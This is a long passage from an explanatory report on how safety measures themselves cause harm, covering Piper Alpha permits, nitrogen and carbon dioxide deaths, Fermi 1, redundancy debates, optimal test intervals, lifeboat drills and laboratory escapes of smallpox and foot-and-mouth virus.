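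The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute. Many of the crew gathered in the living quarters, as their training required, and 81 of them died there from smoke while waiting for instructions. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had concluded that an order to get out by any available means might have significantly reduced the deaths (Hansard, 1990). Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, mostly by climbing down ropes or jumping into the sea. Two members of a rescue boat's crew also died, bringing the total to 167.

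The valve check therefore explains the first explosion much better than it explains the death toll. Another large fire near the gas pipelines could have destroyed the platform in much the same way, even if no one had touched a relief valve. In a 2018 speech, Cullen recalled that consultants had warned in 1986 that a prolonged gas fire would be almost impossible to fight and that the pipelines would take hours to empty. Management had rejected undersea shut-off valves and fireproofing for the structure as impractical.

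### Permits, locks and handovers

Plants control this kind of work with a permit to work, a document that authorises a job and sets out its dangers and precautions. The permit should also prevent anyone from starting equipment that somebody else has taken apart. On Piper Alpha, the pump and its relief valve had separate permits that did not refer to each other. A supervisor signed off the pump's permit that evening so that the crew could restart it. If that permit had mentioned the work on the valve, the crew would probably not have restarted the pump.

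The second permit would have been hard to find, even for someone looking for it. Staff normally kept active permits in the control room, sorted by the location of the work, so permits for the pump and the valve went in different pigeonholes. When they suspended a job, they moved its permit to the safety office and filed it by contractor or trade.

The shift handover was another chance to tell the night crew that the valve had been removed. According to CCPS, the outgoing staff discussed the pump but not the valve, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log mentioned it.

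Physical isolation would have given the operators some protection even if nobody had told them about the maintenance. Maintenance crews can lock the valves on either side of a pump, insert a solid plate into the pipe, or close two valves in a row and open a drain between them. On Piper Alpha, the operators could bring pump A back by restoring its electricity, reconnecting an air supply and pressing buttons on a local panel. If the valves had been locked, they would have had to find out who had fitted the lock and why. A solid plate would have kept condensate away from the open pipe until somebody removed it.

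A hazard review before the technicians removed the valve could have made these precautions part of the job. Reviewers could have asked the obvious question of what the night shift would do if pump B failed, since pump A was its only replacement. Small improvised changes need the same scrutiny. SAFTENG's *Vessel Pressure Testing Fatality (Hydrostatic and Pneumatic)* describes a death in 2005 at a factory that made pressure vessels. After a water test, one vessel drained too slowly, so the staff decided to push the water out with compressed air. The supervisor and plant manager had agreed to this, but using compressed air brought back the hazard that testing with water was meant to avoid.

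Permits often fail because people stop using them as intended. Piper Alpha's rules required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the work together before signing off a permit. These inspections came at the end of the shift, when the operators were busy with their handover, so maintenance supervisors began signing the forms and leaving them on a desk. Signatures and gas-test results were often missing. Cullen found that the system was "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

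Management did not know this, largely because the person monitoring the permits had reported no problems and nobody senior checked independently. There had been a clear warning in September 1987, when a rigger died on the platform after the night shift improvised a lifting job without an additional permit or enough information from the day shift. Occidental pleaded guilty in the resulting court case, but its practices did not improve for long.

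Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators regularly audit both the written procedures and what workers actually do. Macleod and Richardson suggest that managers start with a critical procedure on the night shift.

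## Containment and protective devices that cause accidents

When set to start automatically, Piper Alpha's fire pumps protected most of the crew but endangered the divers working below. Other protective devices have killed people while working as designed.

Barriers do harm mainly by relying on a dangerous substance, by breaking and damaging the thing they protect, or by interacting with the rest of the system in a way nobody foresaw.

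### Nitrogen in place of air

Chemical plants fill tanks and pipes with nitrogen to keep out oxygen, so that flammable liquids inside cannot catch fire. They also use it to flush out flammable or toxic gas before maintenance crews open the equipment. Nitrogen makes up 78% of air and is not poisonous, but a worker who leans into a tank full of it gets no oxygen and can lose consciousness after one or two breaths. The worker gets no warning, because nitrogen has no smell and the body notices a build-up of carbon dioxide much more readily than a lack of oxygen. Most fuels cannot burn in an atmosphere with 10% oxygen, and people lose consciousness below about the same level, so it is hard to prevent fires this way without making the atmosphere dangerous to breathe.

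The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Hazards of Nitrogen Asphyxiation* (2003) identified 85 incidents of nitrogen asphyxiation at American workplaces between 1992 and 2002, which killed 80 people and injured 50. More than 60% of the victims were working in or next to a confined space, such as a tank, a railcar or a trench. About a tenth of those killed had been trying to rescue someone else.

Some workers have died or collapsed while taking precautions. At one plant, workers tested and ventilated a coating tank the day before a contractor was due to clean it. They thought they were blowing in compressed air, but it was nitrogen, and nobody retested the tank before the job began. The contractor collapsed, two employees went in to help, and all three died. Elsewhere, an operator was checking for flammable gas because the plant required a permit for flash photography. Nitrogen from an open pipe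 overcame the operator during the check. Two pipefitters on the same job were wearing respirators, but the operator was not.

A respirator can also deliver nitrogen instead of air. Mix-ups between nitrogen and breathing air accounted for 12 of the 85 incidents and about a fifth of the deaths. At an aluminium foundry, a contractor connected a respirator to a pure nitrogen line that had a paper tag marked "air". These accidents still happen. USW's *Nitrogen Asphyxiation While Wearing a Supplied Air Respirator* (2025), an alert from an American trade union, describes a worker found unresponsive in a spray booth shortly after starting work.

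The total of 80 deaths includes some from nitrogen used for purposes other than safety, such as pushing mineral oil out of a railcar. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board knew only of reported incidents, so the true number of nitrogen deaths was probably higher.

Plants often warn workers about confined spaces without mentioning the gas inside. In a fatal accident at a Valero refinery in Delaware in 2005, nitrogen was escaping from an opening at the top of a reactor. *What is the most dangerous industrial gas?*, an article in the safety magazine ISHN, reports that a sign at the opening warned of a confined space but not of nitrogen. A worker could reasonably have read the sign as a warning only against climbing in, but even standing beside the opening was dangerous.

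### Carbon dioxide against fire

Many electrical rooms, metal-rolling mills and ships' engine rooms have systems that put out fires by releasing carbon dioxide. The gas leaves no residue and does not conduct electricity. It has to reach a concentration of at least 34% to put out a fire throughout a room, but concentrations above 17% can kill a person within a minute.

*Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), found records of 62 accidents with carbon dioxide fire-suppression systems. The accidents killed 119 people, 72 of them between 1975 and the late 1990s. The EPA investigated because companies were phasing out halon, a fire-fighting gas that is much safer to breathe but damages the ozone layer, and it worried that people used to halon would underestimate the danger of carbon dioxide.

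Designers normally add an alarm and a delay so people can leave before the gas arrives. This protects people less when somebody sets off the system by accident than during a real fire, because those nearby may be working on the equipment or may not know what the alarm means. On a US Navy ship, a maintenance worker slipped while repairing a light and stepped on the release valve. On an oil tanker in Brazil, cleaners set off the system below deck and 11 people died.

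The incident table in *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* links about 46 of the 72 deaths since 1975 to maintenance, repairs, cleaning or testing. Tests account for only three of them. Two people died in 1993 on the cargo ship Cape Diamond during a "puff" test, which should have released a small amount of gas. The crew had not cleared the engine room, and more gas came out than anyone expected because the main valve was not fully closed. The third death happened at a Milwaukee car-parts factory in 1985, when gas from a test spread further than the testers expected. Only one of the three testers was wearing a respirator.

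People can miscount when clearing a room. *US Coast Guard Safety Alert 07/17*, published by IMCA, a marine contractors' association, describes a ship whose engineers thought they had accounted for everyone in the engine room but had missed a Coast Guard inspector, who got out unharmed.

### The loose plate at Fermi 1

Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan, used liquid sodium as its coolant. Pumps drove the sodium into a chamber below the core and up past the fuel. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that late in the design, someone worried that if the core melted, molten fuel might run down into the chamber and collect in one place, where the chain reaction could restart. The designers added a cone to spread the fuel out and covered the cone with six thin plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

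In June 1966, while the operators were testing the reactor at gradually increasing power, sensors showed that the sodium leaving some of the fuel was 20 to 25% hotter than elsewhere. By August the difference was 40 to 47%. The operators suspected faulty sensors, so they moved four of the hot fuel assemblies to see whether the high readings would move with them. They restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon, at about 15% power, radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut it down.

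A plate came loose in the Fermi reactor, and the sodium coolant carried it up against the bottom of the core, where it blocked the flow. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, puts the blockage at 97%. Two fuel assemblies began to melt. According to *Fermi*, a page by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), there was no abnormal release of radiation, and the reactor restarted three years and nine months later.

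Investigators took more than a year to identify the object in the chamber as one of the plates, which were about a millimetre thick. Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, reports that they then tested it in a rig and found that it could have blocked enough of the sodium flow to melt the fuel. They also found a screw missing from another plate, so the same thing could have happened again. Lochbaum believes that two plates came loose, whereas the NRC mentions only one. In April 1968 the investigators had still not been able to inspect two of the six positions.

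The plates clearly caused this accident and seem to have had no safety benefit. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, engineers left them out when repairing the reactor because they had concluded that the accident the plates were meant to guard against could not happen. The organisation is a long-standing critic of the nuclear industry, and Lochbaum wrote for it, but the decision to restart without the plates supports its account.

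Lochbaum argues that the designers should have asked what would happen if a plate broke loose. This criticism seems fair even without hindsight, since the plates sat directly upstream of the fuel in a strong current. The designers had studied how the plates would behave during a meltdown, but apparently not during years of normal operation.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow used Fermi 1 to support a much broader argument, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984, argues that major accidents are almost inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means there is little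 slack between the parts, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.

An accident on the EPA's list, at the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey, shows what Perrow meant. In September 1985, workers were cleaning corridor walls with pressurised air and water. Moisture got into the fire system's control panel through gaps in a badly fitted cover and caused a short circuit. The system released ten tons of carbon dioxide into a nearby fuel storage area. The warning bell and light did not work, and 23 people were injured. Washing a wall, fitting a cover and storing fire-fighting gas are ordinary activities, and the designers probably never considered them together.

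Perrow concluded that more safety devices cannot solve the problem, because every device adds parts and connections. He argued that people should not build a system that is both complex and tightly coupled if an accident would be catastrophic. Chernobyl's operators also did not understand one effect of a protective device. The reactor's control rods, which were supposed to cut power, briefly increased it.

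However, an accident is "inevitable" in any system that carries some risk and runs for long enough. If a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year, the chance over a 40-year life is about 0.4%. With 400 such reactors in the world, there would be one accident every 25 years on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rate and the damage. A safety device that halved the rate would be worth having even if it made the system more complicated.

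Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that Perrow identified real dangers but think his conclusion is too pessimistic. In their view, he considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Engineers can also simplify a system by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or by using connectors that fit only the right pipe.

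Gas-specific connectors could have prevented several nitrogen deaths, but people can defeat them. A supplier mistakenly included a nitrogen cylinder in a delivery of oxygen to an American nursing home. The cylinder's fitting would not connect to the oxygen system, so an employee used a fitting from an empty oxygen cylinder as an adapter, and four residents died.

### When a backup adds to the danger

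Engineers rely heavily on redundancy, the use of spare parts that can take over when others fail. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains its appeal. If two components each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and their failures are completely independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. No laboratory could run enough tests to demonstrate such a low figure directly.

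Multiplying the failure rates of a component and its backup underestimates the risk of losing both if the same event can disable them. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet over the Indian Ocean, although the crew managed to restart them. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because a number was too large for it to handle. The identical backup computer had already shut down for the same reason. If each component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and just 1% of failures affect both, the chance of losing both is about 1 in a million. That is a hundred times higher than the simple calculation suggests, but still a hundred times lower than the chance of failure with no backup.

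For a backup to make things worse, it has to add a danger of its own. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded. The other two engines gave ample thrust, but fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems that the pilots used to steer. Suppose that each engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping harmlessly during some period, and a 1 in a million chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. If any one engine is enough to fly on, the risks per million are:

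| Engines | All stop | One explodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 3 | 3 |

With these invented figures, adding a second engine cuts the risk by a factor of 50, but adding a third increases it by half. A third engine might be worthwhile if the engines were less reliable.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gave three reasons why adding guards could make the sites less secure.

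Adding safeguards can make a system less safe in three ways. The first is common-cause failure. If 1% of recruits are working for the attackers, a site with one guard has a 1% chance of employing a traitor, but a site with ten has nearly a 10% chance. The second is that people may shirk when they know somebody else is also watching. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A laundry owner might fit a second relief valve to the boiler, for example, and then decide it is safe to run the boiler at a higher pressure.

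Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the shirking argument depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's example, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everybody's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaced this with a proportional loss, so that each additional guard makes the others 15% or 5% less effective than they were. The chance that at least one guard stops the attack is then:

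| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version implies that six guards are useless, which is hard to believe when many sites employ more. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is. Extra guards might also make the others braver, since people who expect to lose a fight are more likely to run away. With enough staff, a site can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes a single traitor less dangerous.

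Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with all three effects and found support for two of them. Traitors could make a larger force less secure, while shirking wasted effort and worsened the problem with traitors. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they can produce the result but doesn't show that real guards behave this way. Bunn suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

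### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers answered Perrow by studying what they called "high reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents. These included American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. In their account, the leaders of such organisations value safety as highly as performance, people close to the work can make decisions, everyone learns from near misses, and there is a great deal of redundancy. If they are right, complex systems can be safe when people run them well, and redundancy is part of the reason.

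Dulac and colleagues think these examples fit Perrow's theory better than they refute it. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so a controller usually has time to correct a mistake. The system is safe partly because its designers avoided tight coupling. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can also delay its flights in bad weather, which may not be possible in a war. One researcher had defined a highly reliable organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous business still operating would qualify, because one could imagine a failure every second.

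Perrow's terms are also difficult to apply. Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that they are poorly defined, that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents, and that it offers little help to policymakers. Fermi 1 illustrates his complaint about definitions. *When Accidents Are Normal* gives Perrow's definition of a system accident as an unexpected interaction between several failures. The loose plate could have blocked the coolant on its own, so Fermi 1 counts as a system accident only if the operators' distrust of their sensors was a second failure, which the definition leaves unclear.

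The theory may even be impossible to refute. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a plant with a perfect record could still have an accident tomorrow, and that analysts can often decide whether an accident fits the theory by choosing where to draw the system's boundary. A more modest version could be tested by comparing similar plants to see whether those with more safety equipment have more accidents per year of operation.

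### Fires put out and people killed

Judging whether people would be safer without these devices requires knowing roughly how much harm the devices prevent. Carbon dioxide systems are one of the few cases with any figures.

Harmful discharges seem to be rare. The 72 deaths since 1975 come to about three a year worldwide, though the records are certainly incomplete. EPA also reports that one aluminium company set off its systems about 600 times a year. At that rate, the company would have had roughly 14,000 discharges over the same period, compared with 51 recorded accidents that hurt people worldwide.

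This does not show that the systems prevent more deaths than they cause. Many of the aluminium company's discharges probably protected machinery in places where nobody was in danger, and some may have been false alarms. Fire statistics usually do not separate people killed by a fire from people killed by the gas that put it out, which makes the comparison harder. There is even less evidence for nitrogen, because the American death count has no matching estimate of the explosions that nitrogen prevented.

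Germany's experience suggests that installation and maintenance matter a great deal. The country has many carbon dioxide systems, and most release the gas automatically, even in occupied rooms. Yet the EPA's search found only one German accident without a fire, in which a faulty installation led to two deaths at a Dresden art gallery in 1993. Only certified specialists may install these systems, an independent body approves each one, and an expert inspects it at least once a year. Germany's record somewhat supports the high-reliability researchers, although the EPA could not rule out further deaths during fires.

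Most of the recorded deaths from carbon dioxide fire-suppression systems happened when there was no fire, so companies could avoid many of them without giving up the systems. They can clear the room and lock the release valve before anyone works nearby. The system cannot put out a fire while the valve is locked, so someone has to watch for fires and remember to remove the lock afterwards.

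## When more frequent testing lowers safety

Testing an emergency device can reduce one danger while adding another. A hospital's standby generator, for example, can break down unnoticed because it sits idle until the mains fail. Frequent tests find such faults sooner, but each test may also take the generator out of service, add wear or cause an accident, so beyond some point extra tests make the hospital less safe.

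### The best interval between tests

Suppose the generator develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour, and technicians test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. The chance of a fault between one test and the next is about λT. A fault is equally likely to appear at any moment, so on average it lasts half the interval, T/2, before a test finds it. The generator is therefore broken for an average of λT × T/2 hours out of every T hours, or a fraction λT/2 of the time.

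Each test also takes the generator out of service for τ hours, or a fraction τ/T of the time. Its average unavailability, U, is therefore about:

U = λT/2 + τ/T

The first term grows as the interval gets longer, and the second shrinks. U is lowest where its slope, λ/2 − τ/T², is zero, so the best interval is:

T = √(2τ/λ)

If λ is 0.00001 per hour (about one fault every 11 years) and each test takes 2 hours, the best interval between tests is about 632 hours, or 26 days. The generator is then unavailable 0.63% of the time, half because of undiscovered faults and half because of the tests. Weekly tests would raise this to 1.27%, and yearly tests to 4.4%.

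Testing twice or half as often as the ideal raises unavailability by only a quarter. This is useful because engineers can rarely measure the failure rate λ of reliable equipment precisely. If their estimate is wrong by a factor of four, the calculated test interval is wrong by only a factor of two.

### Accidents that tests set off

A test can also hurt people directly. Let f be the expected harm per hour while the generator is unavailable. If the mains fail once every 10,000 hours, and each failure without a generator injures one patient on average, f is 0.0001 injuries per hour. Let q be the chance that a test sets off an accident, for instance by blacking out a ward, and d the average harm from such an accident. Each test then causes expected harm of qd, and the total expected harm per hour, H, is:

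H = f(λT/2 + τ/T) + qd/T

Setting the slope to zero again gives the best interval:

T = √(2(fτ + qd)/(fλ))

If qd is 0.0006, or six injuries in 10,000 tests, the best interval doubles to about 1,265 hours.

| Test interval | Unavailability | Injuries per century, leaving out test accidents | Injuries per century, including test accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 hours (weekly) | 1.27% | 1.1 | 4.2 |
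| 632 hours | 0.63% | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 1,265 hours | 0.79% | 0.69 | 1.1 |
| 8,760 hours (yearly) | 4.4% | 3.9 | 3.9 |

When test accidents are counted, weekly tests do slightly more harm than yearly ones, even though they keep the generator ready much more of the time. A hospital that tracked only the generator's availability would not notice the extra harm.

Making the tests safer helps more than spacing them out. Doubling the interval from 632 to 1,265 hours cuts injuries from 1.4 to 1.1 per century. If the hospital could prevent all test accidents, injuries would fall to 0.55 per century even with tests every 632 hours.

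### When the formulas fail

Both formulas make assumptions that often don't hold for real equipment. They require λT to be small, below about 0.1, which is true even of the yearly tests in the example. They also assume that every test finds any fault present, that technicians repair it immediately, and that λ is constant. The time out of service, τ, matters only if an emergency could happen during it. If the hospital hires a second generator for the afternoon, τ is effectively zero.

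Another assumption is that faults develop while the machine is idle. Some machines fail from the strain of starting, and frequent tests cannot prevent that. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992), a report for the NRC, used figures from earlier studies of diesel generators at nuclear plants. A generator had a 2% chance of failing from the strain of starting, and developed hidden faults at a rate of 0.00002 per hour. With monthly tests, hidden faults would make it unavailable only 0.7% of the time.

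People can also fail to put a device back into service after a test. Suppose a technician leaves the hospital's generator switched off after one test in a hundred, and nobody notices until the next test. The generator is then unavailable for an extra 1% of the time, however often it is tested, because more frequent testing causes more of these mistakes but also uncovers them sooner. In the example, this would raise the lowest possible unavailability from 0.63% to 1.63%.

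The same mistake can disable both a device and its backup. Kim and colleagues point out that an operator who closes two valves for a test may forget to reopen either. They also warn against testing too rarely, because staff who seldom carry out a procedure are more likely to get it wrong.

Wear is harder to include, because each test slightly increases the chance that later starts will fail. Kim and colleagues estimate that each monthly test makes a diesel generator about 0.012 percentage points more likely to be unavailable. They put the benefit of finding hidden faults at about 0.73 percentage points, which the accumulated damage exceeds after 61 tests, about five years after the last overhaul. With quarterly tests, this takes 111 tests, or about 28 years.

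The calculation is a better argument for overhauling the generator than for stopping tests after five years. It compares the wear from all previous tests with the benefit of testing at one interval, but cancelling the 62nd test would not undo the earlier wear, and that test would still have at least a 1.5% chance of finding a hidden fault. The calculation also does not show that quarterly tests are safer, because the total risk after 28 years of quarterly tests is about three times the risk after five years of monthly ones.

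### Tests that shut down reactors

Operators of American nuclear plants had complained that they were required to run too many tests, too often. The NRC had already sponsored research on the subject, including *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981). Kim and colleagues concentrated on the harm that tests can do, including wear, time out of service, mistakes in restoring equipment, and disturbances that shut down a running reactor. A shutdown is not an accident, but the plant then depends on other safety equipment to remove heat from the core, and that equipment may fail.

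Records from 1985 for 30 boiling-water reactors, which send steam from the core straight to the turbine, list 197 disturbances that caused or required a shutdown. Weekly tests of the devices that stop the turbine from spinning too fast caused six of them. In January 1985, for example, a test at the Dresden plant in Illinois exposed a valve contaminated with grease, which stuck open and shut down the reactor.

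Tests of the main steam isolation valves caused another three shutdowns. These valves close the steam pipes after an accident so that coolant cannot escape from the containment building. If one closes while the reactor is running, the reactor may have to shut down. The tests had also uncovered serious problems, including failed relays and a contaminated air supply.

To compare the risks, Kim and colleagues used a model of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Their formula is the second one above with τ set to zero. For the steam valves, it gives a best test interval of 54 days. At that interval, the total risk of core damage from undetected faults and test-caused shutdowns is about 6 in 10 million per year, compared with 7 in 10 million at the usual interval of 91 days. One plant was testing every two weeks, which would raise the risk to nearly 13 in 10 million, based on the same figures.

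Kim and colleagues thought plants could extend the interval between tests to 150 days with only a marginal increase in risk. The increase is 38%, but the risk would stay below one in a million per year.

Three shutdowns are too few to determine the best interval precisely. If all 30 plants tested quarterly, they ran about 120 tests that year, so 2.5% of the tests caused a shutdown. Kim and colleagues used 6.7%, because the Peach Bottom model had a higher rate of such shutdowns than the rate estimated from the 1985 records. At 2.5%, the best interval would be about 33 days. The researchers recommended studying each plant in detail before changing its schedule.

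### Diesel generators and fast starts

A nuclear plant that loses its outside power supply depends on diesel generators to run its safety equipment. According to the NRC's *Item B-56*, plant reports from the 1970s showed that these generators started on only about 94% of attempts, against a goal of 99% for new plants.

The NRC's rules required more frequent tests for generators that had failed several times. This would find new faults sooner, but it could also wear out a machine that was already unreliable. According to Kim and colleagues' figures, wear from testing every three days would double a generator's unavailability in about two years, while wear from monthly testing would take about two decades to do so.

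Plants made the wear worse by testing with fast cold starts, in which operators bring the engine rapidly up to speed and load without first warming or lubricating it. In *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983), NRC reported widespread concern in the industry that this was damaging engines, and asked plants for evidence. Seven months later, in *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), NRC staff said they had concluded that it was, and asked plants how they would reduce the number of fast cold starts.

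In 1993 the NRC issued revised guidance that eliminated these starts and reduced the extra tests after failures. In 1994 its staff proposed removing the extra tests from plants' operating rules altogether (Grimes, *Forwarding of Proposed NRC Generic Letter Regarding Removal of Accelerated Testing*).

Reliability across the industry had reached 98% by the time the NRC was revising its guidance. Gentler testing may have contributed, but the NRC had also pressed plants to set reliability goals and improve their generators, so the figures cannot separate the two effects.

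### Which tests American plants reduced

The NRC's staff completed a wider review, NUREG-1366, in December 1992. They looked for required tests that could disturb the reactor, wear out equipment unnecessarily, expose plant workers to radiation without enough benefit, or waste the workers' time. They relied mainly on engineering judgement and operating experience, and used much less mathematics than Kim and colleagues' report.

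The review recommended less testing in 27 areas for pressurized-water reactors and 15 for boiling-water reactors, according to Marcus (1993), in *Associated Documents for Proposed Generic Letter on Reduced Testing Requirements*. The changes included:

| Equipment | Old requirement | Recommended requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine overspeed valves | Weekly | Quarterly, if the manufacturer agrees |
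| Control rods in pressurized-water reactors | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Backup pumps that supply water to the steam generators | Monthly | Quarterly, at staggered times |
| Remaining diesel generators when one is broken | Every 8 hours | Once within 8 hours, unless staff can rule out a shared fault |
| Spray nozzles in the containment building | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |

The spray nozzles show the danger of relaxing a test because equipment has a good record. At the San Onofre plant in California, tests in 1980, 1983 and 1988 gave acceptable results, but a 1991 test found seven nozzles clogged with material from a coating applied to the pipes in 1977. The NRC kept its recommendation for plants with stainless-steel pipes, but required plants with carbon-steel pipes, like San Onofre's, to justify any change.

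The regulator's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing* (NRC, 1993) invited plants to adopt the changes voluntarily. It stressed that most tests on running reactors were important and that only a small fraction of the intervals between tests should be longer. A later programme let plants set many of the intervals themselves. The method published by NEI (2007), the American nuclear industry's trade body, requires plants to estimate how changing an interval affects the risk of core damage and to reassess the intervals periodically.

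### Lifeboat drills

Tests and drills have directly killed people at sea. *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, covers accidents on merchant ships between 1989 and 1999. Accidents with lifeboats and their launching equipment killed 12 seafarers, the same number as falls overboard or entering confined spaces. The review gives the number of injuries as 87, although its list of accidents adds up to 80. One passage attributes all these deaths and injuries to training or testing, but another attributes only most of the accidents to them.

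MAIB listed 12 deaths from lifeboats and 73 from other causes on merchant ships, so lifeboats accounted for 14% of the deaths, not the 16% it calculated. This share depends heavily on chance, because the 12 deaths came from only five accidents. Without one accident, in which a hook opened too early and six people died, the share would have been 8%.

Steamship Mutual, a ship insurer, describes a joint industry study in 2000 that found most lifeboat accidents happened during routine drills and maintenance. The most common cause was equipment failure, most often in the quick-release mechanism.

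International rules require lifeboats on ships built since July 1986 to have hooks that the crew can open while they still carry the boat's weight. If the crew resets a hook incorrectly after a drill, it can open without warning at any time before the next launch, which can kill people as well as leave them without a lifeboat in an emergency. MAIB found that many crews did not understand the hooks, partly because the mechanisms were complicated and the manuals were poor.

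Drills can also teach bad habits. Before people board, the crew should fasten heavy tackle to hold the lifeboat against the ship. A boat in a drill is usually almost empty, so crews often rely on lighter lines that pull it in as it descends. These lines may break under the weight of a full boat. Captains also hold drills mostly in good weather, because bad weather would endanger the crew. Years of successful drills could therefore give false assurance that a real evacuation would go well.

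MAIB had received no reports of anyone using a lifeboat to evacuate a ship in an emergency during those ten years. Its figures therefore include the harm from drills but none of the benefit. MAIB did know of evacuations elsewhere, such as that of the cruise ship Sun Vista in the Malacca Strait in May 1999, when everyone aboard escaped in calm conditions. Less frequent drills could also leave crews without the skills they need, and the formulas do not account for this.

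MAIB recommended only that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, study whether ships still need lifeboats. If they do, MAIB wanted launching systems that people with little training could operate safely. Less than two weeks after MAIB published its review, another accident killed someone during a drill on the container ship Nicolai Maersk in Auckland. According to TAIC's *Container vessel "Nicolai Maersk", fatality during lifeboat drill, Auckland, 13 February 2001*, the crew had bypassed the winch's safety switches to put the boat away.

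Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) had suggested keeping as few people as possible in a lifeboat during launching and recovery before the maritime safety agency commissioned the consultants Burness Corlett - Three Quays (2006) to propose ways of making conventional lifeboats safer. *Failure of lifeboat winch brake on research vessel Marine Explorer* describes how an incorrectly assembled winch brake let a boat fall, injuring two crew members. Investigators advised the owners to keep people out of suspended lifeboats during planned maintenance and other non-emergency work, with some exceptions. An empty boat can still fall, but the crew can test the hooks and winches as often as before with far less risk to themselves.

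## Making a danger in order to study it

Researchers sometimes have to make the dangerous thing they want to study, because it does not exist yet or survives only in a few freezers. It may be a virus, a chemical design, an AI model or a piece of text. Once it exists, it can escape, and people can steal or copy it. A sealed room may keep a virus in, but it cannot stop someone from making the same virus from the published results.

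### Smallpox in Birmingham

The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, worked one floor above a laboratory that grew smallpox virus. She developed the disease in August 1978 and died a month later. Her mother also caught it but recovered.

The laboratory's research was itself a precaution. Scientists worried that smallpox might survive unnoticed in animals, or that a related animal virus might begin to infect people, so Henry Bedson's team was looking for better ways to tell these viruses apart. The work grew quickly, according to *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980). A new technique needed more virus, and by March 1977 the staff thought their smallpox work had tripled. After Bedson obtained 22 more strains in May 1978, the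 pace and scale increased perhaps tenfold. The team had to finish by the end of the year because the World Health Organization was limiting the virus to five centres.

Shooter's inquiry had "no doubt" that Parker caught one of the laboratory's strains, but could not establish how. It thought the virus had most probably travelled up a service duct to a small room where Parker used the telephone several times a day. Alternatively, a colleague who visited both places might have carried it. Magistrates later dismissed a prosecution of the university, which disputed much of the inquiry's assessment.

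A government advisory group had approved the laboratory in 1976 after an inspector's half-day visit. The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing room, but the inspector trusted Bedson's reputation for care. Bedson then became busy with teaching and administration, and a research student who was not one of the four people named to the inspector did much of the work unsupervised. Staff handled some live virus outside the safety cabinet. The approval required fresh clearance for significant changes, but nobody told the group about them. By 1978, the study was much larger and less well supervised than the one the group had approved. Shooter concluded that such bad habits would have been much harder to develop if the laboratory had had the missing facilities.

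An earlier warning came in 1966, when a smallpox outbreak infected 73 people in the West Midlands. The first was probably a photographer in the studio where Parker later worked. The university held no formal inquiry. Shooter's team later thought the laboratory was the likely source.

### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle near Pirbright in Surrey, where two organisations kept the virus. The Institute for Animal Health studied it in small quantities, while the company Merial grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) concluded there was very little doubt that the virus came from one of the two, because the strain was not thought to be circulating in nature. Its genetic sequence differed from Merial's stock at five positions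 and from the institute's at six, a difference too small to show which was the source.

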